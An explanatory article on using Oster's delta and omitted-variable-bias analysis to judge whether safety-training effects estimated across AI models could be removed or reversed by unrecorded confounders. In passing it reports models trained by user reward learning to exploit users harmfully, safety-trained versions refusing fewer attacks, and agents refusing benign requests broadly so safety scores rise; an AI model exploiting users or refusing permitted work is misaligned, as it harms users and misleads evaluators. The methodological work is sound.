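# Could a small unmeasured confounder reverse an estimated safety-training effect? Oster's delta in comparisons of AI models

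## Estimating a safety-training effect by comparing models

Safety training is training meant to make a language model behave safely, for instance by refusing to help with a crime or ignoring malicious instructions in a web page. A safety test is a set of prompts or tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. The safety-training effect is the change that safety training causes in a model's test score, with everything else about the model unchanged.

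Researchers would like to estimate this effect from existing models. Suppose someone collects thirty of them and finds that the ones with more safety training score higher. Those models are probably also newer and more capable, and they learned from different data, perhaps with less material that teaches harmful behaviour. Any of these differences could have raised the scores, and developers do not publish all of them. Oster's delta, which the economist Emily Oster proposed in 2019, describes how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be, relative to the recorded ones, to remove an estimated effect. Economists report it routinely. Nobody seems to have published an application to safety training, though the statistical problem is the same.

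### The effect that a comparison should recover

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, treat comparisons between AI models as a problem of causal inference. They start from one training recipe, meaning everything about the training that a developer controls (architecture, data, optimiser, random seeds and so on), and one change to it. Applied to safety training, their definition reads:

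effect = E[score with the extra safety training, same recipe] − E[score without it, same recipe]

E stands for the expected value, the average over the randomness in training. The ideal experiment would train many copies of a model each way and compare the two averages. Nobody can afford to do that for the largest models, so researchers use models that other people have already trained, usually once each.

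A plain difference in scores between such models mixes the effect of interest with the effects of everything else that differs. König and colleagues give the example of calendar time. Newer model families need much less computing power to reach a given benchmark score. Better architectures could explain this, but so could training data, which came to resemble the benchmark tasks more closely over the same years. A model from 2026 likewise differs from one from 2023 in how much safety training the developer applied and in nearly everything else.

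A confounder is a factor that affects both how much safety training a model gets and how it scores. Model size is an obvious candidate, but the direction of its effect is hard to guess. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, gave 11 models further training in simulated conversations where some users rewarded harmful responses. Larger models exploited those users less when playing a therapist (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harmful exploitation) but more when playing a general adviser (+0.81). Leaving size out of a comparison could therefore make safety training look better or worse than it is, depending on the test.

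If a researcher has a record of the confounder, a standard remedy is to compare models with similar values of it, but often there is no record. König and colleagues point out that developers of proprietary models routinely keep even the number of parameters secret, and that information about the mix of training data is missing for many open-weight models.

### Short, medium and long regressions

A linear regression fits a straight-line relationship between an outcome and one or more other variables. When safety training is the only other variable, the analyst plots each model as a point, with safety training on the horizontal axis and score on the vertical axis, and draws the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. The slope of that line is the coefficient, which is the predicted difference in score between two models that are one unit of safety training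 apart.

When the regression includes size, the coefficient on training is the predicted difference in score between two models *of the same size* that are one unit of training apart. A variable added for this purpose is called a control. R-squared, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of the variance in scores that the predictions account for. A high R-squared means that the predictions are close to the actual scores, but it doesn't guarantee that any coefficient is a causal effect.

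Masten and Poirier (2026) distinguish three regressions in *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients*. Let Y be the safety score, X the amount of safety training, W1 the recorded controls and W2 the unrecorded factor.

- The short regression predicts Y from X alone. Its coefficient on X is β_short.
- The medium regression predicts Y from X and W1. Its coefficient on X is β_med.
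- The long regression predicts Y from X, W1 and W2. Its coefficient on X is β_long.

Nobody can run the long regression, because W2 is missing from the data. Masten and Poirier still assume that β_long is the quantity of interest. *Included-variable bias* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, objects to treating the longer regression as automatically right. It argues that the coefficients of two different regressions are different quantities, and that each is a biased estimate of the other. β_long equals the safety-training effect only if W1 and W2 together cover the confounders and contain no variables that distort the comparison, and if a straight line is a fair description of the relationship.

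### The bias from one omitted variable

Omitted variable bias is the error in an estimated effect that comes from leaving a confounder out of the regression. Call it B, the medium coefficient minus the long one. The derivation for a single omitted variable starts by writing out the long regression:

Y = constant + β_long·X + γ1·W1 + γ2·W2 + e

The coefficients γ1 and γ2 belong to the controls and the unrecorded factor, and e is whatever remains, which by construction is uncorrelated with X, W1 and W2. Next, let V be the part of X that W1 cannot predict, that is, the variation in safety training among models with the same recorded characteristics. A standard theorem about regression (Frisch–Waugh–Lovell) gives the medium coefficient as the covariance of V with Y, a measure of how far the two move together, divided by the variance of V:

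β_med = cov(V, Y) / var(V)

Now substitute the long regression for Y. V is uncorrelated with W1 and with e, so those terms drop out, and the covariance of V with X is just the variance of V. What remains is

β_med = β_long + γ2·d, where d = cov(V, W2) / var(V)

and therefore B = γ2·d.

*Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) describes this product as the confounder's "impact times its imbalance". The impact, γ2, is the difference in score between models that are one unit apart in W2 but have the same training and recorded controls. The imbalance, d, is how much W2 tends to rise with each extra unit of safety training, again at equal W1. If either is zero, there is no bias. Otherwise, the estimate is too high if they have the same sign and too low if their signs differ.

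In his teaching notes *Specification Error*, Williams (2015) checks the formula on artificial data. He built 500 observations in which the outcome rises by 3 for each unit of one variable and by 2 for each unit of a second, with an imbalance of 0.5 between them. When he left out the second variable, the estimate for the first came to 3 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. He then built another data set with the same two effects but no correlation between the variables. Leaving out the second variable now kept the estimate at 3, even though R-squared fell from 0.68 to 0.47. Unexplained variance biases the estimate only when it is correlated with the treatment, so a regression can leave a lot of variance unexplained and still be unbiased.

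*Mitigating Omitted Variable Bias in Empirical Software Engineering* (Furia and Torkar, 2025) compared the quality of 45 Java and 60 Python software projects, where quality was one minus the share of changes that introduced a bug. Python projects scored lower, with a difference of −0.052 and a 95% interval from −0.094 to −0.010. Adding a rough measure of the programmers' skill removed about three quarters of that difference, leaving −0.012 with an interval that included zero. Collecting more projects without the skill measure would in a way have made things worse, because a larger sample narrows the interval around the wrong number.

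### How an omitted factor shrinks, removes or reverses an effect

In this invented example, ten models with light safety training average 60 points on a safety test, and ten others with heavy safety training average 72. With only two levels of training and no controls, the regression coefficient is the difference between the averages, 12 points.

The unrecorded factor is whether the developer filtered harmful text out of the data before training. Developers did this for two of the ten lightly trained models and eight of the ten heavily trained ones, so the imbalance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The table gives each subgroup's average score under four assumptions about how many points filtering adds.

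| Points that filtering adds | Light training, unfiltered | Light training, filtered | Heavy training, unfiltered | Heavy training, filtered | Effect of heavy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 72 | 72 | +12 |
| 10 | 58 | 68 | 64 | 74 | +6 |
| 20 | 56 | 76 | 56 | 76 | 0 |
| 30 | 54 | 84 | 48 | 78 | −6 |

Every row produces the same overall averages, 60 and 72, so a researcher with no record of the filtering cannot tell the rows apart. If filtering adds 30 points, the bias is 30 × 0.6 = 18 and the true effect is 12 − 18 = −6. In that case, heavy training lowers the scores of both filtered and unfiltered models, but the heavily trained group is still 12 points ahead because most of its models were trained on filtered data.

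Safety training can have a negative effect, leaving a model less safe than before. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) reports an experiment in which one base model refused 82.7% of a set of difficult attacks, while two versions of it with extra training against such attacks refused 37.4% and 26.7%. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) describes a reversal in simulated groups of AI agents, where the same safety intervention reduced a measure of collective harm in English and increased it in Japanese. These results don't show how common such reversals are, but they are reason enough not to rule out the bottom row in advance.

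### Consequences of training and faults in the test

Controlling for every available variable to deal with confounding goes wrong when some of those variables are consequences of safety training. Suppose the training teaches a model to recognise harmful requests, and better recognition raises its score. A researcher who controls for recognition compares models that recognise such requests equally well, which removes the benefit of better recognition from the estimate. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) shows this case in a causal diagram. It applies the rule that researchers should control for common causes of treatment and outcome, but not for variables on the path from one to the other. This rule is hard to apply to general capability, which differs between models for many reasons and which safety training may itself change.

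Controlling for a variable can introduce bias even if the variable precedes the treatment. In one of the diagrams, such a variable affects neither the treatment nor the outcome, but it shares one hidden cause with the treatment and a different hidden cause with the outcome. Controlling for it introduces bias by creating an association between the two hidden causes.

A flawed test is a separate problem that controlling for W2 cannot fix. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that for AI agents, which act through tools, a score that counts refusals of malicious requests mixes real resistance to attack with simply doing less. If safety training makes an agent refuse more requests of all kinds, its score on the malicious ones rises. The long regression would correctly estimate the training's effect on the score, but this would not show whether the agent had become safer.

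Wording can also distort scores. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, describes tests of seven open models on eight benchmark tasks with reworded questions. The expected deviation in performance on a new wording ranged from 10 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model and task. Its direction also varied, and the changes were enough to distort rankings. Such shifts add only noise to a comparison if they are unrelated to safety training. But if models with more safety training do better on a test's wording, the coefficient includes that advantage as if it were greater safety.

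### A zero effect and a reversed effect

If the test is sound, the recorded controls are all proper ones, and the medium coefficient is positive, the remaining doubt is about W2, the unrecorded factor. Masten and Poirier define two breakdown points for it. The explain-away breakdown point is how strong W2 must be before the data are consistent with a true effect of exactly zero, meaning that the safety training did nothing. The sign-change breakdown point is how strong W2 must be before the data are consistent with an effect of the opposite sign, meaning that the training did harm.

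In the invented table, filtering has to add 20 points to bring the effect down to zero and more than 20 to make it negative, which is the order most people would expect. With the imbalance fixed at 0.6, the bias grows steadily with the impact, so the effect cannot become negative without first passing through zero. Oster's delta measures strength as a ratio instead of in points, and Masten and Poirier proved that on this scale, reversing the effect can require a much weaker unrecorded factor than reducing it to zero does.

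## How Oster's delta is built

Economists who cannot run an experiment often check an estimate by adding controls to the regression. If the coefficient on the treatment barely moves, they take this as a sign that factors missing from their data would not have moved it much either. In *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability*, Oster (2013) found that 75% of the non-experimental studies published in three leading economics journals in 2012 examined how the result changed with the set of controls. A researcher comparing AI models could do the same by adding size and release date to a regression of safety scores on safety training, and would probably feel reassured if an estimate of 12 points fell only to 11.

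### Why a stable coefficient can mislead

This habit fails in a constructed example from Oster (2016), a revised manuscript of the same article, which was published as Oster (2019) in the *Journal of Business & Economic Statistics*. A researcher wants to know how much education raises wages. In the constructed data, education has no effect on wages. Wages are the sum of two uncorrelated components of ability, and people with more of either tend to get more education. One component has a variance of 10 and the other 0.1. The researcher observes only one of them.

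| Recorded component | Coefficient without control | Coefficient with control | R-squared without control | R-squared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High variance | 0.202 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.990 |
| Low variance | 0.202 | 0.200 | 0.004 | 0.013 |

In the second row, the coefficient hardly moves, but all of the remaining 0.200 is bias. The control makes little difference because it explains almost none of the variation in wages, as the tiny rise in R-squared shows. A small change in the coefficient is reassuring only if the controls explain much of the variation in the outcome, so Oster scales the change in the coefficient by the rise in R-squared.

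### Recorded factors as the yardstick

The data cannot show how strongly an unrecorded factor is correlated with the treatment. Altonji, Elder and Taber (2005), in *Selection on Observed and Unobserved Variables*, suggested using the recorded factors as a guide. They studied whether Catholic high schools in the United States make pupils more likely to graduate. Among pupils who attended a Catholic school in eighth grade, 98% of those who went on to a Catholic high school graduated, compared with 88% of those who moved to a public one. But the two groups also came from somewhat different families. Economists call this selection, meaning that people with certain characteristics are more likely to receive the treatment.

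Altonji and colleagues use equal selection as their benchmark. They divide the outcome into a part that recorded factors account for and a part that unrecorded factors account for. Selection is equal if both parts have the same relationship with Catholic schooling. This would be roughly true if the survey's designers had picked the recorded factors at random from a large number of relevant ones, none of which dominates, and if a technical condition on how the two groups of factors are related also held. Altonji and colleagues admit that these assumptions are strong, but argue that they are no harder to believe than the assumption behind an ordinary regression, which is that the unrecorded factors have no relationship with the treatment at all.

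They expected the truth to lie between no selection on unrecorded factors and selection equal to that on recorded ones. Researchers choose controls to reduce bias, so the most worrying factors are often recorded. Part of the unexplained variation also comes from luck on the day of a test or from events during high school, which can't have influenced the earlier choice of school. The estimated effect of Catholic schooling on the graduation rate was 8 percentage points assuming no selection on unrecorded factors, and 5 points assuming equal selection. The estimated effect on attending a four-year college fell much further, from 15 points to 2 or 3.

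Altonji and colleagues turn the benchmark into a ratio in the same paper. In their model of graduation, equal selection would bias the coefficient by 0.29. The estimated coefficient was 1.03, so selection on unrecorded factors would have to be 1.03 / 0.29 = 3.55 times as strong as selection on recorded ones to account for the whole estimate. They thought this highly unlikely. The ratio was 1.43 for college attendance and 1.04 for mathematics scores. They concluded that Catholic schools probably had little effect on test scores.

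Few economists adopted the method. Oster collected 76 results from 27 well-cited papers, all of which appeared after the Catholic school study and relied on stable coefficients. Only two mentioned how much of the outcome their controls explained, and only one attempted the ratio. In 45 of the results, adding controls had moved the coefficient towards zero. Oster calculated a median ratio of 0.73 for these 45, and only 30% of them passed the standard of 1.

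### The definition of delta

The 2005 ratio had two limitations that Oster set out to remove. It applied only to a true effect of zero, and it assumed that the outcome would be perfectly predictable if every factor were on record. Her delta is a similar ratio without these restrictions. In the notation of the long regression, where γ1 and γ2 are the coefficients on the recorded controls W1 and the unrecorded factor W2, Masten and Poirier write it as

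δ = [cov(X, γ2·W2) / var(γ2·W2)] ÷ [cov(X, γ1·W1) / var(γ1·W1)]

The term γ1·W1 is the number of points that a model's recorded characteristics contribute to its safety score, summed over the controls if there are several. A covariance divided by a variance is the slope of a regression line, so the second bracket is the coefficient from regressing safety training on those points. It measures how much more safety training a model tends to have for each extra point from its recorded characteristics. The first bracket is the same quantity for the unrecorded factor.

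In an invented set of twenty models, heavy safety training counts as 1 and light training as 0. Ten of the models are large, and being large adds 10 points to the score. Six of the large models and four of the small ones have heavy training, so selection on size is (0.6 − 0.4) / 10 = 0.02 units of training per point. Ten models, half of them large, were trained on filtered data, which adds 20 points. Eight of these and two of the other ten have heavy training, so selection on filtering is (0.8 − 0.2) / 20 = 0.03. If size is recorded and filtering is not, delta is 0.03 / 0.02 = 1.5.

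With a delta of 0, the unrecorded factor is unrelated to safety training and causes no bias. With a negative delta, recorded and unrecorded factors bias the estimate in opposite directions. This can happen when models with favourable recorded characteristics get more safety training, while models with favourable unrecorded ones get less. In the invented panel, filtering has three times the imbalance of size, but its delta is only 1.5 because it also adds twice as many points. Cinelli and Hazlett have criticised the way delta depends on a factor's effect as well as its imbalance.

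### What the method assumes

The score must depend linearly on training and all the other factors. Oster's adjustment corrects for bias from W2, but not for error from fitting a linear regression to a nonlinear relationship. W1 and W2 must also both contribute to the score, and none of W1, W2 and training may be an exact linear combination of the others.

A more demanding assumption is that W1 and W2 are uncorrelated, even though the method uses one to learn about the other. To meet it, Oster redefines W2 as the part of W2 that the recorded controls cannot predict. Suppose size is recorded but data quality isn't, and developers of large models tend to use better data. W2 is then the difference in data quality between models of the same size. This redefinition is always mathematically possible, but Masten and Poirier point out that it makes delta depend also on the unknown correlation between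 size and data quality, so delta is harder to interpret.

The analyst must also supply the long R-squared, meaning the R-squared the long regression would have. It would be 1 if the recorded and unrecorded factors together completely determined the score, but usually they don't. Oster gives the example of measuring earning power by one week's wages or by the average over a year. The weekly figure contains more noise, so its long R-squared should be lower, even though the same confounders affect both. Random variation between runs of a safety test would lower the long R-squared in the same way.

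Some controls belong in every regression but are a poor guide to unmeasured confounders. For example, an analyst might want to adjust for the test version without using it to judge how strongly developers' unrecorded choices correlate with safety training. The analyst includes such controls in both the short and medium regressions and removes their influence from all the other variables before calculating delta.

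### The simple formula

If delta is exactly 1, and one further condition holds, the adjusted effect needs only numbers that most regression tables print, plus the assumed long R-squared:

β_long = β_med − (β_short − β_med) × (R²_long − R²_med) / (R²_med − R²_short)

Adding the recorded controls moves the coefficient and raises R-squared. The formula extrapolates that movement at the same rate per unit of R-squared, until R-squared reaches the value assumed for the long regression.

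The wage example satisfies both conditions, and Oster lists the variances behind it, so the formula is easy to check there, though the arithmetic below is not hers. When only the low-variance component is observed, the coefficient falls by 0.00199 before rounding and R-squared rises by 0.0098. The gap between the medium R-squared and 1 is about 100 times that rise, so the correction is about 100 × 0.00199, or 0.200. The adjusted effect is then zero, as it should be.

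The further condition is that the controls have the same relative importance for the treatment as for the outcome. If one control matters twice as much as another for the outcome, it must also matter twice as much for the treatment. This always holds with a single control. With several, Oster expects it to hold only in "pathological cases". She doesn't recommend the formula as an estimator, though she considers it useful for a quick look at published tables. In her sample of economics papers, the formula led to the right verdict about robustness in roughly 80% of cases but understated the bias by about 40% on average. Masten and Poirier found that economists use it anyway, and that none of the papers in their survey that relied on it discussed the condition. They add that if delta is close but not equal to 1, the data can also be consistent with effects very far from the formula's answer.

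The formula can give a correction of zero even when the bias is large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recorded and an unrecorded factor each add 3 points of bias to the short coefficient, making it 6 points too high. Adding the recorded factor as a control removes its 3 points. But if this control also predicts half of the variation in safety training, the medium regression uses only the other half, and the bias from the unrecorded factor doubles to 6 points. The coefficient hasn't moved, so the formula gives no correction, although the coefficient is still 6 points too high. Oster proves that this can happen even when R-squared rises.

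### The general result

The general result drops the condition on the controls and allows any delta. It follows from writing both kinds of selection in terms of B, the bias in the medium coefficient. Five quantities are available from the data once the analyst has chosen a long R-squared:

- v is the variance of V, the part of X that W1 cannot predict, and p is the variance of the part that it can.
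- a is the variance of the controls' contribution to the score in the medium regression, and c is the covariance of that contribution with X.
- D is (R²_long − R²_med) × var(Y), the extra variance in scores that the long regression would explain.

The bias formula for one omitted variable was B = γ2·cov(V, W2) / v. Since W1 and W2 are uncorrelated, cov(V, W2) equals cov(X, W2), so the covariance of X with γ2·W2 is B·v. The variance of γ2·W2 is D + B²·v, which exceeds D because X already accounts for part of W2's contribution in the medium regression. Selection on the unrecorded factor is the ratio of this covariance to this variance, B·v / (D + B²·v).

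Leaving out W2 distorts the coefficients on the controls too. Their correct contribution to the score is the medium regression's version plus B times the value of X that W1 predicts. This corrected contribution has covariance c + B·p with X and variance a + 2B·c + B²·p. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives selection on the recorded factors, and dividing the first kind of selection by the second gives

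δ = B·v·(a + 2B·c + B²·p) / [(D + B²·v)·(c + B·p)]

This is a rearrangement of the equation that Masten and Poirier use. To find the delta that corresponds to a candidate effect, the analyst subtracts the candidate from the medium coefficient and uses the difference as B. This gives a single number if the short and medium coefficients differ. For a candidate effect of zero, B is the whole medium coefficient, and economists report the resulting value as Oster's delta. Its absolute value is the explain-away breakdown point.

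Finding the true effect B from a given delta is harder than finding delta from a given B. With delta fixed, the equation is cubic in B and can have up to three real solutions, so one delta can be consistent with three different true effects. This happens because delta compares selection on the unrecorded factor with selection on the recorded ones, and changing B alters both. Delta can therefore rise and then fall as the bias grows, so a reversed effect can be possible at a smaller delta than a zero effect. Choosing among several solutions requires an additional assumption, such as a limit on the size of the bias.

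### A cutoff of 1 and a multiplier of 1.3

By convention, a result counts as robust if its delta for a zero effect is above 1. Altonji and colleagues proposed this cutoff for their ratio. Oster defends it because researchers usually collect the controls they consider most important, and because W2 contains only what those controls don't predict. The first reason is weaker for AI models, because researchers can control only for what developers publish, and an unpublished detail such as the mix of training data may matter more than all the published ones.

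By convention, the long R-squared is 1.3 times the medium R-squared, capped at 1. A higher value makes D larger and delta smaller, so this choice can decide whether a result passes. Oster based the multiplier on randomised experiments, where chance decides who gets the treatment. These should have no confounding, so any movement in the coefficient when controls are added comes from small accidental imbalances. A reasonable test should pass nearly all such results. The table gives the share of published results that kept their sign at a delta of 1, counting only those whose coefficients moved towards zero when controls were added.

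| Assumed long R-squared | Non-randomised results | Randomised results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 42% |
| 2 × medium (at most 1) | 27% | 82% |
| 1.5 × medium (at most 1) | 36% | 91% |
| 1.25 × medium (at most 1) | 57% | 97% |

Most of the experiments would fail the test if the long R-squared were assumed to be 1. Oster instead set it to 1.3 times the medium R-squared, so that at least 90% of the 65 randomised results in the sample would pass both this test and a second one, which requires the adjusted effect to stay within 2.8 standard errors of the medium coefficient. About 45% of the non-randomised results pass at 1.3.

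One paper in the sample shows how much the results depend on the assumed maximum R-squared. Nunn and Wantchekon (2011) studied whether the slave trade had reduced trust in Africa and reported that all their ratios were above 1. Their calculation implicitly assumed that unrecorded factors would raise R-squared only as much as the recorded ones had, which was very little. Oster recalculated five of the estimates at a delta of 1. Three kept their sign under the original assumption, but only one did when the maximum R-squared was set to 1.3 times the medium value.

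The multiplier depends on the sample of experiments and on the share of results that the analyst wants to pass. The 2013 version of Oster recommended 2.2, under which 95% of a different set of 76 randomised results kept their sign. For a medium R-squared of 0.3, the older rule gives a long R-squared of 0.66 and the newer one gives 0.39. No one has calibrated a multiplier on randomised experiments with AI models. If the medium R-squared is above about 0.77, the newer rule gives a value above 1, so using it amounts to assuming that the scores are perfectly predictable.

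### Two validation exercises

Oster tested the conventions on data for which she knew the true effect. The first exercise used 7,496 people from the US National Longitudinal Survey of Youth. She regressed wages on education, experience, sex and eight background variables such as race, region and the parents' education. She then treated the fitted relationship as the truth and added random noise until the R-squared was about 0.45, a realistic figure for wages. The true effect of a year of education in these data was an increase of 0.087 in log wages, or roughly 9% in wages.

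She then hid up to six of the eight background variables, in 211 different combinations, and calculated the adjusted effect each time. The range from the medium coefficient to the adjusted effect at a delta of 1 contained the true effect in 89% of cases, compared with 62% for the ordinary confidence interval around the medium coefficient. The actual delta averaged 0.545 and lay between 0 and 1 in 86% of cases. It exceeded 1 in 28 combinations, and 92% of these left out the mother's or the father's education, which a careful researcher would try to include. When only region, marital status and race were observed, the estimate was 0.107, and adjusting it at a delta of 1 lowered it to 0.082.

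This is good evidence that 1 is a sensible upper limit for delta when family background confounds a study of wages. It is weaker evidence for the method as a whole, because Oster built the data to follow a linear model and used the true long R-squared, which a researcher would have to guess.

The second exercise used real relationships between mothers' behaviour and their children's outcomes, from the same survey's data on children. Family background is an obvious confounder. Oster compared the method's results with outside causal evidence, mostly from randomised trials and reviews. She based the long R-squared on how similar siblings are, since they share a family background, and got 0.61 for IQ and 0.53 for birth weight. IQ is measured in standard deviations and birth weight in grams.

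| Relationship | Short coefficient | Medium coefficient | Delta for a zero effect | Outside evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months of breastfeeding and IQ | 0.045 | 0.017 | 0.37 | No |
| Drinking in pregnancy and IQ | 0.176 | 0.050 | 0.26 | No |
| Low birth weight with premature birth, and IQ | −0.188 | −0.125 | 1.37 | Yes |
| Smoking in pregnancy and birth weight | −183.1 | −172.5 | 1.08 | Yes |
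| Drinking in pregnancy and birth weight | −16.7 | −14.1 | 0.96 | No |

All five medium coefficients were statistically significant, so someone relying on the ordinary regressions would have accepted every relationship, including the finding that children of mothers who drank had higher IQs. With a delta cutoff of 1, only the two relationships with outside support pass. How far the coefficient moved would have been a poor guide. Controls shrank the coefficient for drinking and birth weight by only 16%, against 34% for low birth weight and IQ, but they raised R-squared much more in the second case, from 0.004 to 0.251.

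Five relationships are a small sample, and the 0.96 and 1.08 in the last two rows are close enough to 1 that a slightly different long R-squared could have changed a verdict. With a long R-squared of 1, the method would have rejected all five. The choice of formula also matters. For smoking, the general result gives an adjusted effect of −30 grams at a delta of 1, while the simple formula, applied to the rounded figures in Oster's table, gives about −125.

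### The case for using delta

Interpreting a regression on existing data causally requires an assumption about the factors it omits. Reporting only the medium coefficient amounts to assuming that delta is 0. Oster's method replaces this with a range of assumptions, so a reader who finds a delta of 1 too strict or too lenient can try another value and see how the estimate changes.

The method also needs no experiment and no guess about what the missing factor is, and W2 can stand for any number of factors at once. This would be useful in comparisons of AI models, where outsiders often can't list everything that changed between two releases. They would still need suitable recorded controls. Oster warns that the method fails if the relationship between treatment and the recorded factors gives no information about the unrecorded ones.

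Economists have found these advantages persuasive. Masten and Poirier counted 25 papers that formally applied the method in the five leading economics journals between 2019 and 2021. That is more papers per year than used two-stage least squares, a standard technique for estimating causal effects. Fourteen of the 25 reported the delta that would reduce the effect to zero. They described it in different ways, and one paper described it as the selection needed "to reverse the sign of the results", which is a different quantity.

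## A worked example: a reversed effect at a smaller delta than a zero effect

The data for the two panels of AI models below are invented. In each panel, the medium regression gives a safety-training effect of 0.30, and a true effect of zero would need a delta above 1, so both results count as robust by the usual convention. But in Panel A, a delta of 0.75 is enough for a true effect of −0.30. In Panel B, a reversed effect needs a delta above 1, but at a delta just above 1 the effect can be an implausibly large negative number.

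All variables have a variance of 1, so an effect of 0.30 means one standard deviation more safety training raises the score by 0.30 standard deviations. Suppose both panels contain so many models that the coefficients have no sampling error.

### The two panels

Panel A has two recorded controls, capability and the recency of the training data, which are uncorrelated with each other. Safety training has a correlation of 0.6 with capability and 0.2 with recency. In the medium regression, the coefficient is −0.3 on capability and 0.4 on recency. Among models with the same safety training and equally recent data, the more capable ones therefore do worse on this test, perhaps because they are better at carrying out harmful requests. More capable models also tend to get more safety training, so leaving capability out makes the training look less effective. Adding both controls raises the coefficient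 on safety training from 0.20 to 0.30.

A researcher would probably welcome this result. The recorded factors had been masking part of the effect, and one would naturally expect the unrecorded factors to mask more of it.

Panel B has a single control, release date, whose correlation with safety training is 0.5. Newer models get more safety training and also score higher for other reasons, so adding the control lowers the coefficient on safety training from 0.45 to the medium coefficient of 0.30.

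| Quantity | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Short coefficient | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Medium coefficient | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Short R-squared | 0.04 | 0.2025 |
| Medium R-squared | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Assumed long R-squared | 1 | 0.351 |
| p, share of the variance in training that the controls predict | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| v, the remaining share (1 − p) | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| a, variance of the controls' contribution to the score | 0.25 | 0.09 |
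| c, covariance of that contribution with training | −0.10 | 0.15 |
| D, long minus medium R-squared | 0.72 | 0.081 |

In Panel A, a is (−0.3)² + 0.4² = 0.25, and c is 0.6 × (−0.3) + 0.2 × 0.4 = −0.10. A reader who has only a published regression table could get the same values from two identities that Masten and Poirier prove. With variances of 1, c is the short coefficient minus the medium one, and a is the rise in R-squared plus the square of c, which here is 0.24 + 0.01 = 0.25. Such tables usually lack one input, p, which requires a separate regression of safety training on the controls.

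Panel A uses a long R-squared of 1, as Altonji and colleagues assumed, and Panel B uses 1.3 times the medium R-squared, following Oster's later rule.

### One delta for each possible effect

The general result from the previous section matches each candidate effect with a single delta, which Masten and Poirier state as their Theorem 1. With B as the medium coefficient minus the candidate, and all variances equal to 1, it becomes

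δ(B) = vB(a + 2cB + pB²) / [(c + pB)(D + vB²)]

For a true effect of zero in Panel A, B is 0.30. The numerator is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.226 = 0.04068 and the denominator is 0.02 × 0.774 = 0.01548, so delta is 2.63. For a true effect of −0.30, B is 0.60. The numerator is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.274 = 0.09864 and the denominator is 0.14 × 0.936 = 0.13104, so delta is only 0.75.

### Panel A: controls that raise the estimate

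The table splits delta into its two parts for a range of possible effects.

| True effect | Selection on the unrecorded factor | Selection on the recorded factors | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.083 | −0.256 | −0.32 |
| 0.10 | 0.161 | −0.088 | −1.82 |
| 0 | 0.233 | 0.088 | 2.63 |
| −0.10 | 0.294 | 0.256 | 1.15 |
| −0.30 | 0.385 | 0.511 | 0.75 |
| −0.60 | 0.448 | 0.660 | 0.68 |
| −3.00 | 0.273 | 0.309 | 0.88 |
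| −10.00 | 0.096 | 0.099 | 0.97 |

As the candidate effect falls from 0.30 towards 0.05, delta becomes more and more negative, without limit. At 0.05 delta is undefined, because selection on the recorded factors is zero there. Just below 0.05 delta is very large and positive. As the effect falls further, delta drops to 2.63 at an effect of zero and to a minimum of 0.68 at an effect of −0.60, then climbs slowly towards 1. The explain-away breakdown point is therefore 2.63, and the sign-change breakdown point is 0.68.

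Delta is large at a zero effect because its denominator is small. The denominator depends on the long coefficients on capability and recency, which change with B. Each long coefficient equals the medium coefficient plus B times the control's correlation with training, which is 0.6 for capability and 0.2 for recency. If the true effect is zero, B is 0.3, so the long coefficient on capability is −0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 = −0.12 and the one on recency is 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.46. The covariance between their combined contribution and training is then 0.6 × (−0.12) + 0.2 × 0.46 = 0.02. Because the two terms nearly cancel, the recorded factors have almost no overall relationship with safety training, and even modest selection on an unrecorded factor is large by comparison.

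At a true effect of −0.30, the long coefficients are 0.06 and 0.52. Both are now positive, so their contributions to the covariance don't cancel, and the covariance is 0.14. Delta falls because selection on the recorded factors is almost six times as strong as it was at a true effect of zero, while selection on the unrecorded factor is only 1.65 times as strong.

The unrecorded factor that reverses the effect has a smaller delta than the one that reduces it to zero, but it is more closely related to safety training and matters more for the score. Masten and Poirier's proof shows how to build an unrecorded factor that fits any candidate effect. In Panel A, the factor for a true effect of zero has a correlation of 0.20 with safety training, and a one-standard-deviation increase in it raises the score by 0.88 standard deviations. For a true effect of −0.30, the correlation is 0.37 and the increase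 in the score is 0.97 standard deviations. The second factor has the smaller delta only because delta compares it with the recorded factors, whose estimated role also differs between the two cases.

The unrecorded factors in this example have to be powerful because a long R-squared of 1 assumes that they explain all the remaining variation in scores. With Oster's multiplier, the long R-squared would be 0.364, and the deltas would be 14.7 for a zero effect and 2.35 for an effect of −0.30. Reversal would still need the smaller delta, but neither value would alarm someone who considers only moderate effects. The sign-change breakdown point would be 0.97, at an effect of −3.6, which hardly anyone would believe. Panel A is fragile in practice only if unrecorded factors could explain a large part of the remaining variation.

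### Conflicting answers at a delta of 1

Many economists skip breakdown points and report a single adjusted effect at a delta of 1. The simple formula from the previous section gives 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.72 / 0.24 = 0.60 for Panel A, twice the medium coefficient. The general result gives something else. When delta is 1, the cubic terms cancel and the equation for B reduces to

0.06B² + 0.138B − 0.072 = 0

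Its solutions are about 0.44 and −2.74, so the true effect is either −0.14 or 3.04. An effect of 0.60 corresponds to a delta of 0.37.

The simple formula fails because the two controls' relative importance for the score differs from their relative importance for training. The formula requires each control's coefficient in the medium regression to be the same multiple of its coefficient in the regression of training on the controls, but the multiple is −0.5 for capability and 2 for recency. Masten and Poirier prove that, if the recorded and unrecorded factors are uncorrelated, this condition holds in the long regression exactly when it holds in the medium one, so a researcher can check it in the data.

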